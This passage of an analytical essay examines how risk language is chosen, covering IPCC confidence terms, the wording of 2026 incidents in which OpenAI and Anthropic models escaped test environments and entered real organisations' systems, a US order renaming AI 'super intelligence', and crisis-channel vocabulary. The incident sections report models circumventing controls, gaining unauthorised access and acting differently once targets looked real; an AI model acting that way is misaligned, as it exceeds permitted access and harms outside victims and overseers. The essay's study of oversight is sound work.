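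AI companies should copy the review date but not the automatic lapse, because a model that can write working cyberattacks will still be able to do so next month, whereas a terrorist plot can collapse in two weeks. If nobody has reviewed the evidence by the stated date, a capability tier should stay in force with a public note that the review is overdue.

### Understatement by careful scientists

Writers can also understate a danger without outside pressure. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment. The average confidence was "medium" and the average likelihood term was "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms made up at most 8 per cent of the total in any part of the main text or summaries. Herrando-Pérez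 and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how firmly scientists agree that people are changing the climate.

They offer three explanations. The first is the IPCC's rules, which allow the surest conclusions to appear with no grade. The second is that a single well-established effect often has many possible causes. The IPCC states as fact that the planet is taking up extra energy, then grades ten separate drivers, six of them at low or medium confidence. The third is political. Opponents search the reports for mistakes, and they had found a bad one in the previous assessment, which called it "very likely" that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035. Authors who expect such attacks have a reason to choose the weaker word, which their opponents can then quote as proof of doubt.

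The count is good evidence that the IPCC's language is cautious, but not that it is *too* cautious. The average is lower because the count leaves out plain facts, and because authors often report a "likely range" by convention when they could have chosen a wider range with a stronger word. Averaging ranks also has the usual problems. Showing understatement requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, as Mandel and Barnes did when they found Canadian analysts underconfident.

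The three explanations could still apply to an AI panel. Its members could have excellent evidence that models are getting better at hacking, but weak evidence on a dozen ways criminals might use them. If they state the first finding without a grade and mark the rest "low confidence", a minister reading quickly will see mostly doubt. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues would give settled facts their own top grade, which adds one word.

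Caution can also lead to overstatement. Butler found that British assessments were "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", which inclined officials towards the worst case. An AI panel could include some members who fear raising a false alarm, as climate scientists do, and others who fear missing an attack, as intelligence officers do. Its published wording may then depend on who edits last.

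### How people worded two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's Claude models had internet access by mistake and entered the systems of three organisations.

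On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title presents the victim as a partner and mentions no attacker. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that the company's models "circumvented controls" and "compromised" parts of Hugging Face's systems. New evidence can't fully explain the more direct wording, because OpenAI had already disclosed in July that an agent used an unknown flaw to break out.

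Anthropic blamed a "configuration error". The headline of bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) uses "breached", and the article also mentions the configuration error. Chan (2026) used "hacked into" in the Associated Press article *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler used "unauthorized access".

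| Wording | What it gets right | What it leaves out or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Security incident during model evaluation" | When it happened | Who attacked whom |
| "Configuration error" | How Claude reached the internet | That Claude entered anyone's systems |
| "Unauthorized access" | The owners had not agreed | How the models got in and what they did there |
| "Breached" | An outside organisation was the victim | Whether the model knew the target was real |
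| "Broke out" | What OpenAI's models did | Claude didn't have to break out, because the internet connection was open |
| "Hacked" | The models used hackers' methods | Many readers will assume they meant harm |

"Configuration error" and "security incident" both fail the test for a softer noun, because either could also describe an evaluation that crashed without anyone outside noticing. But "configuration error" describes the cause more exactly than "broke out" does, and it becomes a euphemism only when it stands alone. It also can't explain everything that followed. All three Claude models had the same chance to stop, but *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real.

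"Unauthorised access" is probably the best short phrase, although it sounds mild. It names the wrong done to the victims without implying a motive. It also describes a serious matter in law, since the main American law against hacking prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization".

The milder account of the models' motives is also fairly well supported. OpenAI said that its models had acted without malice and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). His company was the victim, so he had less reason than OpenAI to describe the agent's motives generously. Calling the models "rogue" would make the incident sound more dramatic but tell readers very little more about it.

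Press reports can drop caveats too. Anthropic said the models ran without the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, which makes the incidents less alarming for ordinary customers. But it also said the models had their usual safety training, which makes the incidents more alarming for everyone else. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Leaving out this rate makes the problem seem more common than it was, though a report that gives only the rate omits the three victims.

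People also disagreed about what kind of failure OpenAI had described in August. Coulton reported OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on signs that the company had missed or ignored, and IANS used the headline *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). All three descriptions can be accurate, but they call for different fixes. An alignment failure requires the company to train its models differently, while a response failure may only require people to check the alerts.

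The machine-written explanation in the OECD incident monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breach to a "malfunction" of the models caused by misconfigured test environments. This confuses where the fault lay. The environments were faulty, while the models were carrying out an attack their testers had assigned, against targets that turned out to be real.

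### Who gains from which word

A company that sells AI to banks would rather its customers read "configuration error" than "breached". Its lawyers would agree, since a plaintiff can quote the company's own account in court. A company about to sell shares has the same motive to play down bad news, but investors can sue if it leaves out a serious risk. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its own automated research threshold, which suggests that it does not always understate.

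Alarming words can also benefit the people who use them, because they bring publicity and make a model sound powerful. A company that wants regulation, perhaps because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't, gains from sounding worried. A safety group that depends on donations may gain too.

Claude Mythos attracted this suspicion. Anthropic limited access to the model and claimed that it had found thousands of critical flaws, in every major browser and operating system. Tom's Hardware complained of "a lot of marketing hype" in the accompanying document of more than 200 pages, and pointed out that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly. It also reported that Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix over 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which suggests that the warning had substance even if it also served as advertising.

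A company gains from using strong words for what its model can do and weak words for what the model did without permission. These incentives don't cancel out, because they apply to different subjects. Readers can look for both by comparing a company's launch announcements with its incident reports. If the model "finds and exploits" flaws in the announcements but "experiences unexpected connectivity" in the reports (both phrases are invented examples), the company is choosing its verbs for effect.

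Companies can reasonably defend mild early wording by saying that they don't yet know what happened. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it saw that Claude *may* have reached the internet, and identified the three incidents the next day. "May" was accurate on 23 July but would have been a euphemism a week later.

### Which remedies would work

Outside graders are the obvious remedy, but their value depends on who decides what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and they produced 91 pages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place, although by OpenAI's own account the behaviour had emerged in May. They could therefore describe the attack in detail, but OpenAI remained the main source on the weeks in which it missed the warnings. Graders should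 be able to widen their scope, or should at least state on the first page what they were not asked to examine.

Assessors also need control over how others use their names. Butler thought that publishing the dossier under the JIC's authority put more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear". He suggested that ministers could publish their own case and have the JIC check the intelligence in it, without attributing the document to the committee. An AI company borrows authority in much the same way when it writes "reviewed by outside experts" above its own conclusions. Butler also wanted the JIC's chairman to be "demonstrably beyond influence, and thus probably in his last post", a standard few AI evaluators could meet because most hope to be hired again.

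Publishing dissent is comparatively easy. In the UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), ministers agreed that when the Joint Intelligence Committee can't reach consensus, its chairman will record the dissenting views in a note on the face of the assessment. The committee also began printing a box on how much evidence it had. Both are good ideas that an AI panel could adopt now. But the note covers disagreement within the committee, and Jones's section worked below it, so the section's preference for "intelligence suggests" might still have appeared only in the minutes. An AI company should therefore let the team that ran the tests add its own sentence to the published assessment, even if every executive disagrees with it.

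Opponents will quote that sentence out of context, as they do with the IPCC's cautious findings. Saying how many people dissent, and on which point, limits the damage. When the American reviewers reported an even split on colours, the homeland security secretary learned that experts did not support the existing system. Nobody could present the split as a rejection of alerts themselves.

The best way to handle a moved threshold is a change log that gives the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. It should also show the latest model's grade under both versions, because readers can rarely work out the effect of an edit themselves. The same practice suits incident reports. OpenAI added dated updates to its July statement, and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections are not a sign of failure, but that silently changing the claims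 would be. A log can't stop a company from lowering its standards, but it makes the change public.

Fixing the wording before the results are known removes the most temptation. The colour-coded alert had fixed words and still failed, so the organisation also has to fix the criteria for using them and the facts that every statement must include. For an incident, these would be whose model acted, whose systems it entered, whether it had permission, how it got in, how often this happened and what nobody knows yet. Anthropic's case might then have read:

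> Three of our Claude models entered the live systems of three organisations without permission. We had set them to attack fictional targets, and an error in the test environment gave them access to the internet. We found six such runs among the 141,006 we reviewed. The models did not have the misuse filters we use for customers, but they had their usual safety training. We are still investigating why they behaved differently after seeing evidence that the targets were real. We will date any correction to this statement.

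A form leaves little room for a press officer to soften the wording or an alarmed campaigner to exaggerate it. It has no space for praise of the president or the company, so it would have kept out the praise that Ridge gave in August 2004 and later regretted. Some events will fit the form badly, so the organisation should allow a free paragraph at the end for whatever the fields miss.

Whistleblower protection is the last resort, for when someone has got round the other remedies. If "likely" in a draft becomes "may" in the published version, outsiders can't tell, so only an employee can report it. After Butler's review, Britain gave the JIC's analysts access to a confidential counsellor, and the defence ministry did something similar for its intelligence staff. These channels let people object without risking their careers, but readers of the assessment may never hear of the objection. An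 AI company's channel should lead to somebody outside the company who can see both the draft and the final text, and order a correction. The protection also has to cover wording explicitly. Laws that protect only reports of crimes or imminent danger would not help an employee who complains that "breach" became "incident", since choosing a softer noun is rarely illegal.

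## Agreeing on words between rival states

Two governments can use different words for the same danger for years. Each has reasons to want its own word adopted, and nobody has the authority to correct a government. By contrast, an employee can report a company that changes "breach" to "incident".

A country can lose money or power because of a risk grade. If an international panel graded a type of AI model as a critical danger, a government could cite the grade to justify regulating its own companies, ending sales of advanced chips to a rival, or demanding that the rival stop building such models. A country that is behind in AI may therefore want a high grade for the most advanced models, while the leader may want a low one, unless it hopes to justify export controls.

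An argument of this kind followed the Trump administration's decision on 12 June 2026 to block foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended the models worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but a European lawmaker said the episode proved that the US held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies. The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk* describes a cable of 16 July in which Rubio, the US secretary of state, told diplomats to contest the phrase. The cable offered milder descriptions of US policy, such as "pausing narrow uses", and didn't mention the ban. "Kill switch" exaggerates what the government did, since it has no button that turns models off. But "narrow" is a poor description of a policy that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.

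### How delegates bargain over climate terms

Researchers have studied this kind of bargaining most closely at the IPCC. After scientists write a report, government delegates meet to approve its summary line by line. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes the arguments at one of these sessions, held online in July and August 2021.

Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline statement about human influence on the climate. As a compromise, the delegates kept the word but changed "climate system" to "atmosphere, ocean, and land". India then argued that the evidence for human influence was not equally strong for all three. The session's co-chair, the climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia accepted it after one more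 small edit.

In another sentence, Saudi Arabia wanted to call something the "main" rather than the "dominant" cause of warming, because "dominant" isn't an official IPCC term. The delegate also argued that "more than 50%" meant "likely" and not "very likely", which confused a share of the warming with a level of certainty. The published summary defines a "main driver" as one responsible for more than half of a change, and "very likely" describes how sure the authors are that the share is that large. A scientist can be 95 per cent sure that a gas caused at least 50 per cent of the warming.

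Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean, instead of stating it as a fact. The authors answered that natural variation could temporarily hide the difference.

That question drew an informative answer, so a delegate who asks about a likelihood term isn't necessarily obstructing. *Uncertainty* bases its charge of cynicism on how the Saudi delegation raised such points more persistently than any other and regularly urged the deletion of text that the authors could not quantify or at least clarify. The IPCC had introduced its official terms to make claims more precise, but the delegation was using them to remove claims that didn't fit them.

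The authors attend the session, where they can defend their original wording, and sometimes they succeed. Their traceable accounts help by linking each sentence in the summary to the evidence in a chapter. The chapters get much less political scrutiny, so a finding that delegates weaken in the summary survives in full there, but ministers mostly read the summary. Authors also leave some contentious findings out of the summary beforehand, so part of the bargaining leaves no record.

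Neither of the two international AI reports goes through a session where government delegates approve the wording, because the writers control the text. Governments may eventually ask for one, with some reason, since it's harder for a government to dismiss a sentence that its own delegate approved. If an AI panel agrees to this, it should let delegates ask for clearer wording but not change a probability or a confidence level. It should also publish the original version of every sentence that the delegates alter, so that readers can see the changes, though a delegation could still waste time.

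### The order to say "super intelligence"

The United States has changed its official term for artificial intelligence. At a summit in July 2025, Trump said of the word "artificial", "I can't stand it", according to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*. On 22 September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that the word made the technology sound fake and that US documents would use "super intelligence" from then on. The same day, a State Department official emailed the bureau that handles the UN, telling staff to change every reference, as Boston 25 News' *US diplomats told to say ‘super intelligence’* reports.

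Before ordering US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between that term and "superior intelligence". About 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and the order cites no other consultation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

The president signed the White House order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times printed the full text. Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", a phrase that the order doesn't explain. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations, contracts, grants or historical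 documents.

For now, the new term means exactly what "artificial intelligence" already means in one section of US law. CounselStack's *Definitions* reproduces that section, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition is so broad that it includes spam filters as well as the most capable models.

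Agencies quickly began to comply. NIST announced that it was updating its communications, and its October incident guidance already used "SI". An October cable extended the rule to emails, speeches and job titles throughout the State Department but left legal language unchanged, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

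### The case for the new name and the case against it

The order's main argument is that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 research workshop proposal, and today's systems can do far more than he and his colleagues envisaged. The White House argues that the old term implies mere imitation of human thought, while the new one "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology, according to a fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes.

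This view has some merit. "Artificial" reveals little about what a system can do, and a reader who takes it to mean "fake" might not take the dangers seriously. Because the interim definition copies the old one, anyone who knows about the change can convert a document back by replacing two words. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order also changes no statute and imposes no duties or penalties on private companies.

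The most serious objection to the name is that it already had another meaning. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines more intelligent than itself, according to Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" in a 1998 paper as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* notes that scholars have used the word since the 1990s for machines that don't exist yet.

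Members of Congress used the word in roughly that sense in the same week as Trump's speech. On 23 and 24 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, or that could wipe out humanity or take away its power, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither bill has become law.

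| Term | Spam filter | Current frontier model | Machine far better than people at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in the order | Included | Included | Included |
| "Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| "Artificial superintelligence" in the bills | Excluded | Open to argument | Included |

A senator who says "we must ban superintelligence" wants to outlaw a kind of machine that nobody has built. Someone who knows only the order's vocabulary would think the senator wanted to outlaw spam filters, because the order uses a term that sounds the same and differs in writing only by a space.

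Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence". Readers wouldn't be able to tell whether the report was about today's chatbots, agents that act by themselves, or a future system smarter than any person. Statements of likelihood would be ambiguous too. "It is unlikely that super intelligence will cause mass deaths by 2030" might mean that existing systems are fairly safe, or that nobody will have built a superhuman one by then.

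The new name also sounds like a grade, with "super" at the top of a capability scale. But every system gets the name, so it doesn't help an official decide which ones need safeguards. The order's stated reason for choosing the term is the "promise" and "limitless opportunities" of the technology. Praise is normal in advertising, but a risk report needs a neutral name.

Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and mentions a poll in which 71 per cent of people wanted stricter rules. If that was the aim, the effect is uncertain, because people could find "super intelligence" either more reassuring or more frightening than "artificial intelligence".

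Other critics object to the government telling people what to say, and their objection grew stronger as Trump's statements went beyond the order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY". On 27 October he complained about *The Wall Street Journal* and announced that the government would soon ban the old term in all relevant documents "and everywhere else", according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Trump betiltja a mesterséges intelligencia elnevezést* (2026). On 28 November he criticised a Fox News presenter and wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would "soon be making that term mandatory".

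The SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process that weighs costs against benefits, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The SEC has announced no details. Such a rule would matter for risk communication because companies must use their filings to warn investors about serious risks. An investor who read that a company's "super intelligence" might act without permission could reasonably imagine something much more capable than the company's product.

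IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that Billy Binion, a journalist at *Reason*, compared Trump to the progressives whom conservatives accuse of policing language. The comparison is fair for the threats against journalists and companies. It is weaker for the order itself, because governments routinely tell their own staff which terms to use, as Directive 203 does for American intelligence analysts.

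The industry has mostly kept the name "artificial intelligence". In October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still using it widely, although their leaders had signed a White House accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title. Elon Musk, however, announced that he would rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, according to *Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report from 24 Chasa.

### The definition due in November

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" that reflected the abilities the order describes. He also had to assess whether the new definition should change or replace the legal definition of AI, and list the laws Congress would need to amend. The deadline fell on 28 November, the day Trump posted about the SEC.

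No draft has become public, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline. He only had to send his proposal to the president, and Arnold & Porter noted in early November that the order doesn't specify whether anyone else will see it. Only Congress can change the definition in law, so the copied one remains in force.

A new definition could cause more confusion than the new name has. Suppose a federal report in October 2026 counted 500 "SI incidents", including mistakes by spam filters and hiring tools, and Congress decided in 2027 that "super intelligence" meant only the most capable systems. If a later report left out those mistakes and counted 50, readers might think that AI had become ten times safer. Agencies could prevent this by printing their definition next to every count.

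Even without a new law, federal documents now use different terms from international standards, state laws and companies' internal rules. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns that this could make compliance harder, particularly if Congress later broadens the definition and the states don't follow.

### One dialogue with two names

The US government used the new term in diplomacy before Trump signed the order. He met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in late September. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

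Trump wrote that Xi seemed to prefer the new name, and according to the American account, both sides agreed to it. Beijing's reported position was only that it valued Washington's use of the term, a polite response that does not commit China to anything. Xi has not commented publicly, and his interpreters kept using the Chinese term for "artificial intelligence", according to Reporter.gr.

Trump's reason for the change doesn't apply in Chinese. The Chinese term for AI is *rengong zhineng*, and *rengong* means "made by people", without the suggestion of fakeness that "artificial" can have in English. The literal translation of "super intelligence", *chaoji zhineng*, is Chinese researchers' term for a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. Chinese officials who adopted it would seem to be announcing talks only about such machines, excluding existing AI.

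Two governments can hold a dialogue under different names, each using the one that suits it at home, as long as they agree on the subject. Without that agreement, American officials might come prepared to discuss every kind of AI, while Chinese officials wonder whether the Americans have secretly built something superhuman. A one-page list of the systems and incidents that the dialogue covers would settle this, even if each side gave the list its own title.

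### Safety, security and *anquan*

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security, including AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

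In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from accidents and from models that behave in unintended ways. AI security usually means protection against people who attack, steal or misuse a system. The two overlap, since an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test raises both issues. But English speakers noticed when Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute, and argued about what the change meant for the institute's work.

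The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese newspaper could translate the old and new names of Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, identically, and readers would not see from the name that British policy had changed. Translating from Chinese is harder because the translator has to choose between the two English words. China's framework with five risk grades has "Safety" in its official English title, but "Security" would be equally correct.

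The translation of *anquan* affects who comes to the meeting. If a Chinese official proposes cooperation on AI *anquan* and the translator writes "safety", the American side may send scientists who test models. If the translator writes "security", it may send intelligence officers, or refuse because it suspects an attempt to learn about American defences. Both governments can avoid this problem by describing the harm they want to prevent. Phrases such as "preventing models from acting against their developers' instructions" and "preventing criminals from stealing models" are long, but each means the same thing in both languages.

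### Which governments stand behind the reports

Governments supported the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* by nominating members of its advisory panel. The panel for the January 2025 edition included nominees from 30 countries, among them the United States, China, Britain, India and Saudi Arabia. The list for the February 2026 edition still includes China, Britain and India, but not the United States.

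| | United States | China | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 report | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser | Comment on drafts |
| 2026 report | Not on the list | Nominated an adviser | Give technical feedback |
| UN panel | Voted against the appointments | Voted for the appointments | Appoint the members |

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed at its release that the United States had declined to back it. The report doesn't explain why, so any reason is partly a guess. The most likely reason is the administration's general dislike of international bodies that might constrain American companies. According to Mondaq, Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could hold back innovation. But the report creates no such structure and recommends no policies. There is no public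 evidence that the administration rejected a particular finding, and American scientists and companies still took part in the review.

A government can nominate an adviser without agreeing with the text. China never approved any of the 2026 report's wording, so Chinese officials can quote it when it is useful and ignore it otherwise. An IPCC summary commits governments slightly more, because they approve its text.

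The General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel by a resolution in August 2025. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), two members come from China: Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Haitao Song, who runs an AI institute in Shanghai. The article names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation.

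Fudan University's summary also shows how a national reading of the report can differ from the text. It praises the report for not treating AI simply as a threat and highlights its mentions of Chinese open models. A safety campaigner in Washington could instead summarise it by quoting its warning about loss of control. Both summaries would be accurate, but a minister who read only one would get a very different idea of the risk.

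The panel's mandate excludes military AI and autonomous weapons. The largest group of governments to support a scientific report on AI therefore has no shared text on the uses most likely to cause a crisis between them.

### What joint glossaries have achieved

Rival states have already agreed on a shared nuclear vocabulary. In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms in their four languages, after several years of work led by China. Russia had annexed Crimea the year before, so governments can evidently agree on definitions even when they disagree about most other things.

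Scientists began agreeing on terms before governments did. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control experts published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have worked on a shared list of AI terms as part of an unofficial dialogue. Such experts can admit that a term confuses them without embarrassing a government, though their definitions don't bind anyone.

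Nobody has shown that a glossary prevented a crisis, and it would be hard to show. Glossaries also tend to work best for technical terms, which cause the fewest arguments. The nuclear powers could all accept a definition of enriched uranium and still disagree about whether a missile shield is defensive. States writing an AI glossary would probably define "training run" easily but struggle to agree on "loss of control".

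When the two sides can't agree on a definition, they should print both, with an example that meets only one. For "loss of control", one side might require that nobody can stop the system, while the other might require only that it has acted without permission. An agent that escapes for an hour before its developer shuts it down would meet only the second definition. An official who read the entry would know in advance that the two sides would classify such an event differently.

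Shared definitions of incidents have had more practical use. Regulators in the United States, Russia and China all use INES for nuclear accidents, and each country grades its own accidents. A government is more likely to join a system in which rivals can't grade its accidents, though it may then be slow to give them a high rating. AI has no equivalent. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, but China isn't an OECD member, and the American definition of a control incident doesn't require harm to have occurred.

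Diplomats can reasonably object to precise definitions because vague words sometimes let both sides back down. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. China held the American crew and demanded an apology. The US ambassador eventually wrote that his country was "very sorry" for the death and for the plane's landing without permission. China could present this as an apology, the United States could deny that it was one, and China released the crew. China might have held them longer if the two countries had agreed on a definition of "apology".

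That argument applies to blame and to the titles of meetings, but not to facts the other side needs to protect itself, such as which computers an agent has entered. A government can be exact about those facts and still leave open who was at fault.

### What a crisis channel needs before the first call

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the computers of a power company in southern China. An American official uses the new channel to report an "SI control incident", the correct term under the October guidance. A Chinese interpreter who has never seen the guidance translates the term word for word, and the Chinese duty officer takes it to mean that a superhuman machine has gone out of control inside the electricity grid.

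A message could avoid all the disputed terms:

> At 18:10 UTC on 3 March, a software agent run by an American company entered computers at the power company named below. We have found no sign that anyone instructed it to do so. We think it very likely (80–95%) that we have stopped every copy. Our confidence in this is low, because we have not seen the power company's records. We do not know whether the agent changed any settings. Please check the addresses in the attached list. We will write again at 20:00 UTC.

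The message doesn't contain "AI", "SI", "safety", "security" or "control", and its one likelihood term comes with numbers. It is better to send such a message in writing than to speak it, because the receiving side can check the translation and pass on the exact text.

The two governments would still have to agree on several things beforehand. They need a threshold for sending a message, or one side will report every escaped agent and the other will report none. Near-misses should probably count if an agent reached the other country's systems, even if it did nothing there. Each side needs to know who may send a message at night without a minister's approval. They should also agree that a report isn't an admission of legal responsibility, or lawyers will delay reports.

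No vocabulary can make the message believable, because a government that had ordered the attack could send exactly the same words. The recipient will want evidence, such as the agent's logs and the company's instructions to it, but the sender may not want to reveal how its best model works. The governments should therefore decide in advance which records they would hand over, and perhaps which outside experts could inspect the rest, although this will be much harder to negotiate than a glossary.

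The two states can test the wording with little effort. Each month, one side could send a description of an invented incident, and the other could reply with what it thinks happened, how likely it is that the danger is over, and what it would do next. If the American sender meant a contained accident and the Chinese reply describes an attack, the two teams can find the word that caused the mistake and replace it.
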